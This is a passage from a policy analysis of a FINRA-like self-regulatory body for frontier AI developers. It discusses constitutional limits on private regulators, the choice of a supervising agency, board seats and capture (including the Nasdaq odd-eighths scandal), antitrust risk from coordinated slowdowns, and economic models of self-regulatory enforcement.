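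The horse racing law remains in force in most of the country. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that an injunction keeps HISA from enforcing its rules in Louisiana. Texas has stayed outside the scheme and cannot simulcast its races. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld the law before 2025 but had not ruled again by mid-2026.

A loss for HISA would not automatically invalidate FINRA, because the SEC has stronger powers and can enforce securities law itself. Thomas would likewise let the AI supervisor bring its own cases against developers. The SRO would then not be the only enforcer, but it could still open an investigation that nobody in government could stop. Congress could fix this by letting the supervisor halt or take over any of the SRO's cases. That would answer much of the Fifth Circuit's objection, and it would take little time because the supervisor might use the power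 once a year. Congress has good reason to write the law to satisfy the stricter court, because a developer with business in Texas could try to bring its challenge there.

### Expulsion, suspension and juries

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered FINRA's expedited process to expel Alpine, a brokerage. Expulsion is FINRA's harshest penalty. The court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits, and it barred FINRA from enforcing an expulsion until then, but it allowed FINRA to hold the hearing. Because the court ruled at a preliminary stage, it did not finally decide what the Constitution requires.

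The reasoning matters for any penalty that causes harm before an appeal ends. An expelled brokerage may lose its customers before the SEC acts, and the SEC took four and a half years to review Frank Black's case. A 60-day suspension of an AI model would end long before a review like that was finished. But if the supervisor had to approve the suspension first, a dangerous model would stay available while the supervisor decided.

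Thomas's July plan avoids most of this difficulty because the government supervisor would suspend models already in use. The SRO's inspectors could send their evidence and recommend a suspension, and a government official could order it the same day. The Cato Institute arrives at a similar division of roles because it distrusts private power.

Giving the supervisor the power to impose large fines raises another problem, the right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not fine an investment manager for fraud before one of its own judges. The Seventh Amendment protects the right to a jury in cases like those that common-law courts heard, and the Court found that a fine for securities fraud was similar enough for that right to apply. The SEC must now seek such fines in federal court.

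A private body can argue that the right to a jury applies only against the government, but that argument is not secure. The Sixth Circuit upheld FINRA's sanctions against Eric Smith, who had asked for a jury, but InvestmentNews reported that the court also raised doubts about the jury question. A government supervisor could not make this argument. If it accused a developer of lying to evaluators, the charge would closely resemble fraud and would probably require a jury. A missed pre-deployment test has no obvious counterpart in old common law, so the supervisor might be able to fine a developer for it without a jury.

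Fines already lose much of their effect through delay, and a jury trial would add years to that delay. *Jarkesy* is a much weaker obstacle to an order to repeat a test or withdraw a model, because such an order is not a fine. The constitutional cases therefore point towards the same penalties that seemed most credible for practical reasons, which are limits the supervisor can quickly impose on a single model.

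### More punishment requires more review

SAFA avoids almost all of these problems as long as it stays voluntary. Its members would follow its rules because they had agreed to, and it would hold no government power for a court to take away. For the same reason, it could do nothing to Meta if Meta declined to join. The table shows what a voluntary body could do and how much government control a compulsory one would need. The last column is a cautious reading of the cases, since the courts have not settled every point.

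| What the body does | Voluntary body | Compulsory body |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes optional tests | Free to do so | Free to do so |
| Writes rules | Bind only those who agree | Agency must approve them and should be able to change them |
| Collects fees | From those who agree | Agency should approve the amount |
| Demands records | Only under a contract | Agency should be able to stop or approve the demand |
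| Fines a developer | Only under a contract, and the developer can resign | Agency must be able to review the case afresh and should be able to stop it earlier |
| Expels a developer | Developer loses membership but keeps its business | Agency should review the decision before it takes effect |

A compulsory registration body would be fairly safe legally. If it collected forms and fees while an agency set the fees and punished those who did not file, it would resemble the arrangement in *Consumers' Research*. The enforcement model carries the legal risk, and its supervisor needs lawyers and judges as well as engineers.

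The government could also give a voluntary body's standards legal force without giving the body any power. An agency could examine the current version of SAFA's test for hacking ability, invite comments and adopt that version as its own rule. A law that automatically adopted every future version would be much riskier, because SAFA could then change legal duties by revising the test.

The Cato Institute argues that the approvals, appeals and procedures that satisfy the Constitution bring back the delays a private body was supposed to avoid. This is partly right, because an SRO would have little advantage in speed when it punished a developer. But it could still update tests and carry out inspections, which make up most of a regulator's daily work, faster than an ordinary agency, as long as the supervisor had enough staff to approve routine changes in days.

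### The Washington Legal Foundation's objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, thinks no amount of supervision would make a FINRA-like AI regulator constitutional. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause and that an AI version would too. The clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, the courts or heads of departments appoint less senior ones. FINRA enforces federal law and writes rules, but its staff and directors were not appointed in either way.

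Morgan states as fact that FINRA is unconstitutional, a conclusion his foundation asked a court to reach in its brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Fifth Circuit, though hostile to HISA's enforcement powers, rejected the same argument about HISA's directors. It applied a test from a 1995 case about the passenger railway Amtrak, under which a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by statute to pursue government objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The government does not appoint HISA's directors, so the court treated HISA as private and its directors as outside the clause.

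The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* finds this answer inadequate. An officer is someone who holds a continuing position and exercises significant federal authority, so a court should look at the organization's power rather than its label. Otherwise, the government could escape constitutional limits by giving its work to a company. This criticism is serious for a private body whose decisions are final, but it has less force against one whose rules and penalties depend on an agency, because properly appointed officials then make the final decisions. Courts are divided over HISA on how much real control such officials need.

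An AI SRO would have to remain legally private while accepting close government supervision. In a later Amtrak case, the Supreme Court also considered whether the government controlled the railway's budget and specified its daily operations. Thomas would let the supervisor approve the SRO's budget and veto candidates for its board. Neither power amounts to appointing a majority of the directors, so the SRO would probably remain private. He also suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors, which is riskier because Congress itself would be choosing people to exercise federal power. His other suggestion, a temporary selection committee, would be safer.

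If the Supreme Court accepted Morgan's argument, an AI SRO could still be allowed if a government AI agency appointed its board. The SEC appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in this way. In 2010, the Supreme Court approved that method of appointment but struck down the members' strong protection against dismissal. An AI SRO's board appointed in the same way would lose much of its independence from the president.

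The SRO's independence became more valuable after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the case of an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed. Thomas reads the result as allowing the president to remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore sees no reason to choose a supervising agency for its formal independence, and relies on the SRO's private board to keep AI rules stable from one administration to the next.

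The board could provide only part of that stability. A president who wanted weaker rules could tell the supervisor to reject strict ones, and one who wanted to punish a particular developer could have the supervisor bring the case. The board could keep its expert staff, publish its objections and refuse to draft what the president wanted, but it could not keep a rule in force after the supervisor had lawfully repealed it. A stronger guarantee would conflict with the nondelegation cases, in which courts upheld the role of private bodies because public officials made the final decisions.

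### Choosing a supervisor

The government supervisor Thomas proposes would approve the SRO's rules and budget, hear appeals, and examine and punish the SRO. It would also set the membership threshold and write the rules for open-weight models. No existing agency is ready to do all of this.

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Long experience of supervising SROs | Lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological tests |
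| FTC or FCC | Each already supervises a private body | Political baggage and cultures poorly suited to AI |
| A successor to CAISI in the Commerce Department | Technical expertise in testing models | Commerce traditionally promotes industry |
| A new agency | No inherited habits | Hardest to pass through Congress and could take years to build |
| Several agencies, each with its own private body | Knowledge of particular dangers | Developers could look for the most lenient supervisor |

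Thomas also considers the Treasury, which he thinks too distant from the technology, and the Energy Department, which he says has no regulatory culture. Committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome. He chooses CAISI but would split it. The part that tests models before release and coordinates with other agencies would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology and become the supervisor. Work on standards, international coordination and foreign models' abilities would stay in the institute, which is not a regulator.

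This is the most convincing option, mainly because a supervisor that cannot judge a test has to accept the SRO's opinion of it. But CAISI has had unstable leadership and may already be short of resources. It would also need lawyers and judges to handle appeals, while the SEC already has them. Congress could let the new agency borrow experienced SEC staff for its first few years.

Commerce has restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that it is willing to act against a large developer and weakens the fear that it would only promote the industry.

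The Cato Institute prefers several small private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in the risk that body handles. One for cyberattacks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set a minimum level of testing for all of them. The scheme suits narrow products, since a model built for one purpose would face only the relevant rules. Frontier models can do many things, so each would need approval from several bodies. It is also unclear which agency would supervise tests of whether a model could escape its developer's control.

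### What the executive could do without Congress

Thomas says a full SRO needs a statute that turns CAISI into a supervising agency, makes membership compulsory and the rules binding, and exempts safety cooperation from antitrust law. His proposed levy on computing providers and ban on hosting uncertified foreign models would also need legislation.

Before Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The Act allows officials to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims over actions taken under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored such an agreement in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of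 medical equipment during the pandemic.

Under Thomas's plan, AI developers would use an agreement of this kind to form an early version of the SRO. This body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that complied. Companies would have a reason to join early, because Congress might later adopt the standards they had helped to write.

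This route would suit the group behind SAFA, which already wants common standards and has no law to protect its cooperation. It would also involve a government agency from the start. But a developer could leave at any time, and a later president could end the government's sponsorship. The plan would also need the support of a White House that has already abandoned one draft order on AI regulation.

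A self-regulatory body could prepare for a statute by recording its tests, its reasons for each standard and any disagreements with CAISI. Congress could then let it apply for registration, as the Maloney Act let associations of securities dealers do in 1938. The supervisor could refuse registration until the body accepted the powers of review that compulsory membership requires.

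## Board seats, conflicts of interest and competition law

The board of a self-regulatory body approves its rules and budget. The companies that fund the body want seats on the board, partly because they understand the technology and partly because the rules affect their profits. FINRA gives its member firms a minority of the seats. Its predecessor, the NASD, gave dealers far more influence, and in the 1990s it failed to act while they kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide.

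### Who sits on FINRA's board

In July 2026 FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. FINRA's by-laws allow 16 to 25 governors and require public governors to outnumber industry ones. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms, with up to 150 registered brokers, choose three, medium-sized firms choose one, and large firms, with 500 or more, choose three. The board fills the other industry seats and all the public ones.

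A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker. The by-laws count anyone who has worked for a broker in the past year as industry, so an executive could qualify as a public governor little more than a year after retiring. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a related worry, "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Checking governors only at appointment would miss these changes, so a body should ask them every year about new jobs, investments and consulting work.

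### The odd-eighths scandal

In the early 1990s the NASD both regulated brokers and owned Nasdaq, the electronic market where many of them traded shares. Nasdaq dealers offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a higher one, and kept the difference, called the spread. Quotes for most stocks moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 of the most active Nasdaq stocks, using quotes from 1991. For 70 of these stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8). Similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges traded at the full range of eighths. If every dealer keeps to even eighths, the spread is at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would then lose at least $250 to the dealers, compared with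 $125 at a spread of one eighth.

Christie and Schultz could not rule out an agreement among the dealers, though the pattern did not prove one. Newspapers reported their findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. A second study, by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris, showed that on 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen abruptly started using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by almost half. The dealers' costs cannot have halved overnight, so competition probably had not set the earlier spreads.

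The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996 and settled with them on terms that included recording some of their traders' telephone calls. Investors' lawsuits cost the industry about $1 billion. In an August 1996 report on the NASD, the SEC described dealers telephoning competitors to complain when those competitors narrowed a spread. It also found that the NASD had evidence of the pricing convention years before the academics published but had not properly investigated. Dealers had also influenced the NASD's choice of targets. The NASD vigorously pursued small firms that used Nasdaq's automatic order system to profit from dealers' slow quotes, but did much less about dealers who reported trades late or refused to honour their own prices.

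In 1995, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman recommended that the NASD separate regulation from running the Nasdaq market. The NASD gave each task to its own subsidiary in 1996 and later sold Nasdaq. Its settlement with the SEC reserved at least half the seats on its boards and main committees for people from outside the industry. The settlement also put professional staff in charge of daily regulation, brought in professional hearing officers and committed the NASD to spend $100 million over five years on better oversight.

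The SEC supervised the NASD throughout this period, so a supervisor alone does not prevent capture. Two outsiders exposed the convention because they could get records of the quotes and compare Nasdaq with other exchanges. Outsiders could not check an AI body in this way if it kept its test results secret. The body could at least publish how long each test took and which companies received exemptions or extra time.

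### Seats for a dozen companies

Thomas's rule is that independent governors should outnumber industry governors by two or three. If an AI body had 12 members and each held a seat, the board would have 26 or 27 governors. He therefore prefers elected industry seats, although he accepts that the founders may each insist on a seat at first. Five elected industry governors and seven independents would make a board of 12.

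An elected governor needs votes from several companies and so has less reason to push a rule that helps only one. But elections can shut out a minority. If each company casts one vote per seat, seven of the twelve companies can fill all five seats by voting together. Cumulative voting would prevent this by giving each company five votes that it could put on a single candidate. Any three companies could then guarantee themselves a governor by putting all 15 of their votes on one candidate, because the other nine companies would have only 45 votes, or nine for each of five candidates. FINRA protects small firms more simply, by reserving seats for them, and an AI body could reserve one for developers of open-weight models.

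Thomas would have a nominating committee with an independent majority propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. This would prevent the industry from installing an ally without the independents' support, and it would give companies less excuse to dismiss the independents as ignorant or hostile.

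However, three of the five industry governors could block every candidate. They might gain from doing so, because if three independents' terms ended and nobody replaced them, the five industry governors would outnumber the four remaining independents. Thomas does not explain how the board would break such a deadlock. Departing governors could stay until their successors took over, or the supervisor could choose from the committee's candidates after 90 days. An independent who wanted a second term would need the votes of three industry governors, and so would have a reason to avoid antagonizing them. A single six-year term would remove that pressure and fit Thomas's preference for staggered terms of more than four years.

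A board that is independent of the companies may still have no one representing the people AI might harm. Gondwe (2026) wants a majority of the board to represent the public interest, as proposed in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. The Council on Foreign Relations would reserve seats for public-interest organizations and allied governments. Including allied governments would be harder, because their representatives might lack the clearances needed to discuss cyber and biological tests.

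### Ownership, jobs and expertise

Several large developers own parts of others. Microsoft has about 27 per cent of OpenAI, rights to its intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Google is also an investor in Anthropic. If Google, Amazon and Anthropic each had a governor on the board of 12, their governors could together block any independent candidate. The three companies also compete, so their governors would not always vote together, but the body could still limit each group of financially linked companies to one elected seat.

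The test of independence also has to cover more than employment. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do business with so many universities and companies that a professor who receives donated cloud computing might have a material relationship with a member. Paul Christiano, for example, could advise SAFA after disclosing his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but someone in his position should not hold one of its independent seats.

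Some alleged ties are much weaker. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, links the testing organization METR to Anthropic through a charitable funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, but acknowledges METR's claim that it takes no money from AI companies. Disqualifying people for such indirect links would exclude much of a small field, so disclosure is a better remedy.

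#### People who change jobs

Thomas would borrow engineers from the companies to help draft rules, and they would later return to their employers. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows the risk. An executive of the dominant maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees and helped produce an official letter that cast doubt on a rival's device. His company's salesmen then used the letter against the rival. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the executive had not acted for its benefit. Engineers on loan should therefore have no role in decisions about particular models.

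Moves from the body to its members are just as awkward, since an inspector who hopes for a job at OpenAI may treat it gently. Gondwe calls for limits on such moves. The Council on Foreign Relations wants evaluation to become a lasting profession instead of a route to a job at a frontier company. The body could require former inspectors to take a year's paid leave before joining a member. In the earlier $200 million example, if ten of the 100 technical staff left each year on salaries of $1 million each, this would cost $10 million, or 5 per cent of the budget. An unpaid ban would be cheaper but would discourage good people from working for the body.

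#### Depending on the companies' knowledge

Capture can happen even when governors are honest, because they will tend to accept the developers' view of a test if almost everyone who understands it works for a developer. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks board composition has never solved this problem, and proposes separating three functions and their funding. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but not for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Public-interest institutions such as RAND would carry out the evaluations.

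Having people outside the industry write the specifications would protect the standards better than adding one or two independent governors. It would also give up part of an SRO's main financial advantage, because someone outside the industry would have to pay for the work. The sum might be manageable, since drafting rules costs far less than testing models. But the drafters would still need to learn about new models from the companies that built them.

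### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that is much smaller than Google or OpenAI. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Gomez accuses the largest developers of forming a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology develops. According to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026), he thinks the solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry.

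Gomez compares the plans to the SEC's treatment of credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies a special status without publishing criteria for others to earn it, and 25 years later there were still three. This account omits several agencies that the SEC recognised in between and that later disappeared through mergers. The comparison is still a useful warning for SAFA, which plans to set the qualifications for auditors. Publishing the criteria and letting anyone apply would address much of this concern. Gomez also recalls that European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law in 1985, after arguing that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

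Others make similar accusations. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) fears that a handful of companies will decide who can work at the frontier and what they may research. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules written by large developers to an approval process for generic medicines designed by the makers of the original drugs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, so he too has a commercial interest in the argument.

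#### Do training costs already exclude small firms?

The content of an SRO's rules can do far more damage than its fees, which are all that Thomas addresses in replying that taking part costs little compared with frontier computing power. Suppose the body required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. A large company that runs its model on its own servers could comply easily, but no amount of money would let a developer of open-weight models comply, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A narrower rule could require the developer to show, before release, that outsiders could not easily retrain the model to give dangerous help.

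Training costs may also be less of a barrier than they seem. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on American models' answers, which would have reduced its costs. Either way, the leading companies had a new rival, and a strict rule on open weights could keep its products off the market.

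The large developers may not agree on such a rule. OpenAI and Google signed an open letter in support of open models, while Anthropic did not, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, nevertheless agreed with the letter that open-weight models widen access and strengthen competition. Signing a letter is easy, so the companies' votes on standards would be better evidence. The table lists other evidence that could help settle the dispute.

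| What to examine | Result that supports the cartel charge | Result that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures | Small developers fail more often with equally dangerous models | Equally dangerous models fail equally often |
| Waiting times | Small developers wait longer for the same test | The wait depends on the model |
| Founders' own models | The rules almost never delay them | The rules delay them when tests find problems |
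| Open-weight models | A ban regardless of test results | Limits only on models that independent testers can make dangerous |
| New developers | Fewer enter even though training becomes cheaper | Entry rises as training becomes cheaper |

With about a dozen members, differences in failure rates could easily be due to chance. Written reasons for each decision would therefore be as useful as the totals, and independent testers would need to repeat some of the disputed tests. The Washington Examiner article on a FINRA for AI proposes that any compulsory regime expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would give lawmakers a deadline for examining the evidence, and the largest members would know that Congress could let the regime expire if it were obviously biased.

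### Why an agreed delay is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer may delay its own model for any reason, but if two rivals agree to wait, customers cannot turn to whichever would have released first. Before the summer's proposals, Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

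Under US antitrust law, a good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition made them careless would be making a similar argument. A common safety test would be easier to defend, because it would help customers compare products on safety and choose between them.

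On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and they seek triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk and went ahead.

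The plaintiffs agree that AI development needs to slow down but want each company to answer for its own conduct, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Their main difficulty will be proving that the companies had an agreement. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed only "variations" of Amodei's idea. Praising a proposal does not commit a company to carrying it out. By late October the parties were arguing over SpaceXAI's attempt to move its part of the dispute to arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026).

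Even a weak antitrust case could deter small companies from joining a body such as SAFA. In a conspiracy case, a plaintiff can collect all the damages from any one defendant, and that defendant cannot make the others pay a share.

Much cooperation on safety is less dangerous than this. Several experts cited in the Indian Express article point to an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. A company can warn competitors about a new attack without revealing when it plans to release its next model. The authorities' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have helped companies with harder cases, but the government withdrew them in December 2024. A consultation on new guidelines closed in May 2026, and aicentral found no replacement after that. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,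 call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

### What supervision protects

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) began when the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two nonmember firms in Texas, without giving the firms an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed their owner's antitrust claim. It held that securities law could displace antitrust law only as far as necessary to make the securities system work, and the SEC had no power to review the disconnections.

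In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the fixed commissions charged by the exchange's members. Fixing commissions would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing, but the SEC had direct authority over them and had actively reviewed them for years. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Court considered whether the conduct was central to securities regulation, whether the SEC had authority over it and used that authority, and whether antitrust suits could produce conflicting requirements. The SEC also supervised the Nasdaq dealers' self-regulatory organization in the 1990s, but it had never approved the dealers' avoidance of odd-eighth price quotes, and the Justice Department could sue them.

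An AI statute could avoid years of litigation by explicitly stating the exemption from competition law. The exemption should cover safety rules that the supervisor has approved and the exchanges of information needed to apply them. If the supervisor ordered every developer to wait 30 days for a test, the developers could obey together without fear of an antitrust lawsuit. The exemption should not protect them if they privately agreed to wait another month or discussed prices at a meeting about the test.

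SAFA would have no supervisor whose decisions could displace antitrust law. The White House Accord encourages its signatories to meet about standards, but a president cannot repeal the Sherman Act by signing an accord with companies. Subscribers could sue even if the Justice Department approved of the meetings.

### Private standards and *Allied Tube*

SAFA could still write voluntary standards, but its members would have to be careful about how they adopted them. *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a model safety code that a private association wrote and many state and local governments adopted as law. One company proposed that the code allow the plastic pipes it made for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

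The steel companies had followed the association's voting rules, and they argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit the public, but only if the procedures keep companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. Plastic pipes may have posed a fire risk, but the steel companies had packed the meeting rather than persuading the association on technical grounds.

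If three developers of closed models controlled SAFA's votes and declared open-weight models unsafe, an excluded company could rely on this case. SAFA could reduce this risk by giving other developers and independent experts real voting power, publishing the technical evidence behind each standard and allowing appeals. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives it another reason to adopt open and balanced procedures. Courts weigh the benefits of standard-setting by a body with such procedures against the harm to competition. If the body also notifies the authorities, it faces only ordinary damages rather than triple damages.

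The law protects the standards body, but not the companies that take part in it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be safest if SAFA published a test and each company decided separately what to do about a model that failed. But a company that held its model back could still lose customers to one that did not.

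## When self-regulatory bodies police their own members

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), by the economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, concludes that a body that serves brokers would investigate them less often than customers want, unless it expected the government to step in. Other researchers have since tested this idea in the laboratory, and the histories of several industries offer rougher tests.

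### The DeMarzo model

A customer gives a broker money to invest. The investment returns either a high amount, *H*, or a low amount, *L*. Only the broker sees the result, so when the return is *H*, he can report *L* and keep the difference, *H − L*.

The customer can discourage this by offering a success fee, *f*, for reporting a good result. Investigations also discourage it. Suppose *p* is the chance that someone investigates a report of a bad result, and a broker caught lying loses everything he kept. Honesty then pays if:

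*u(f) ≥ (1 − p) × u(H − L)*

Here *u* is the value the broker places on a sum of money. The more often someone investigates, the smaller the fee needed to keep the broker honest.

The SRO moves first and chooses *s*, the share of bad results it will investigate. The government sees this choice and adds its own share, *g*, so the total share investigated is *p = s + g*. Each customer then either hires a broker or puts the money elsewhere. The SRO tries to maximise the brokers' gains, and the government tries to maximise the customers' gains. Customers pay for all the investigations, and government investigations cost more because the government has less information.

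Brokers prefer rare investigations because customers then have to pay them larger fees. But the SRO doesn't stop investigating altogether, since very high fees would drive away customers with good alternatives. It chooses how often to investigate much as a monopolist chooses a price, even though the brokers compete with one another.

#### A numerical case

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) illustrate the model with numerical examples in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. In their main example, the investment returns 200 with a probability of 25 per cent and 20 otherwise. An investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40. The values of customers' alternatives are spread evenly between 5 and 105. Given the risk attitude they assume for brokers, the smallest fee that ensures honesty is *180 × (1 − p)²*.

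The payoffs in the table are theirs, and the fees and shares of customers follow from their assumptions. Brokers' and customers' payoffs use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Who investigates | Share of bad results investigated | Success fee | Customers who hire a broker | Brokers' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
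| The SRO, with no threat from the government | 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| The SRO, under threat | 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |
| The government alone | 67% | 20 | 35% | 8 | 6 |

If the government cannot investigate, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32 per cent of bad results and the brokers' payoff is 17. If the government can investigate, it would respond to that rate by investigating another 32 per cent at four times the cost, and the brokers' payoff would fall to 10. If the SRO did nothing, the government would investigate 67 per cent and the payoff would be 8. The SRO does best by investigating 67 per cent itself, because the government then has no reason to investigate more and the brokers' payoff is 11.

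Customers get 13 instead of 7 in this outcome, even though the government never investigates anyone. If the government did all the investigating itself, they would get only 6, because its investigations are so expensive. The threat of government enforcement therefore benefits customers more than the enforcement itself would.

The threat works only if the government can investigate at a reasonably low cost. In this example, a government working alone would investigate a share of *1 − c/120*, where *c* is its cost per investigation. If that cost rose above about 82, the government would investigate less than the 32 per cent the SRO chooses anyway, and the SRO could ignore the threat. An agency that had to hire outside experts for every test of an AI model might be in this position.

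#### When the government cannot see the SRO's effort

*Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) shows that the SRO gains by announcing strict inspections and carrying out lax ones if the government learns only afterwards how thorough they were. The government expects this and does all the inspecting itself. In the example, brokers get 8 and customers get 6, so both are worse off than under a visible threat.

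He tested this version in Prague with 216 people, who played the SRO or the government for ten rounds. In the last few rounds of the main version, the government did all the investigating in 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. In the earlier experiments by Van Koten and Ortmann, where the government could see the SRO's choice, players behaved much as DeMarzo and his colleagues predicted. Players had a payoff table, which real regulators don't, so these results are better evidence that the reasoning is sound than that regulators follow it.

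Van Koten concludes that the government needs to supervise the SRO, but perhaps only lightly, by checking that it carries out the inspections it announced and punishing it if it doesn't. For an AI body, a supervisor could check how long testers had each model and how much computing power they used, which would cost far less than repeating the tests.

Reputation may not fill the gap. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) presents a later model in which an SRO's investigations can displace the penalties that customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere. A seal of approval from SAFA could have this effect if it persuaded banks to stop testing the models they buy.

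The 2005 model probably understates the problem for AI. The SRO in the model investigates only because dissatisfied customers can leave. The victims of a biological weapon or a hacked hospital may never have been the developer's customers, so they can't respond by leaving. An SRO that served only its members would have even less reason to look for dangers to these people than for fraud against customers.

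### Brokers who keep their jobs

The government supervises FINRA and membership is compulsory, yet many brokers with bad records stay in the business. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses records on all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. The records came from FINRA's BrokerCheck and covered 1.2 million people, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

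Seven per cent of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and the share exceeded 15 per cent at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues calculate that a previous offender was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Firms punished offenders, and about half lost their jobs. But PLANADVISER reports that 44 per cent of advisers with misconduct records found work at another firm within a year. Their new firms paid less and had more misconduct on record. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was most common at firms serving ordinary investors, and in counties where people were richer, older and less educated. They suggest that some firms specialise in customers who don't check an adviser's past, while others use a clean reputation to attract those who do.

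A public register may not be enough to discipline an industry. BrokerCheck held the information customers needed, but it helped only those who knew it existed and checked it.

The study cannot show that a government agency would have done better, because there is no comparable group of brokers that FINRA doesn't oversee. It also doesn't count misconduct that nobody discovered. According to Kahn, whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase, and the study's figures for large firms make that accusation more plausible.

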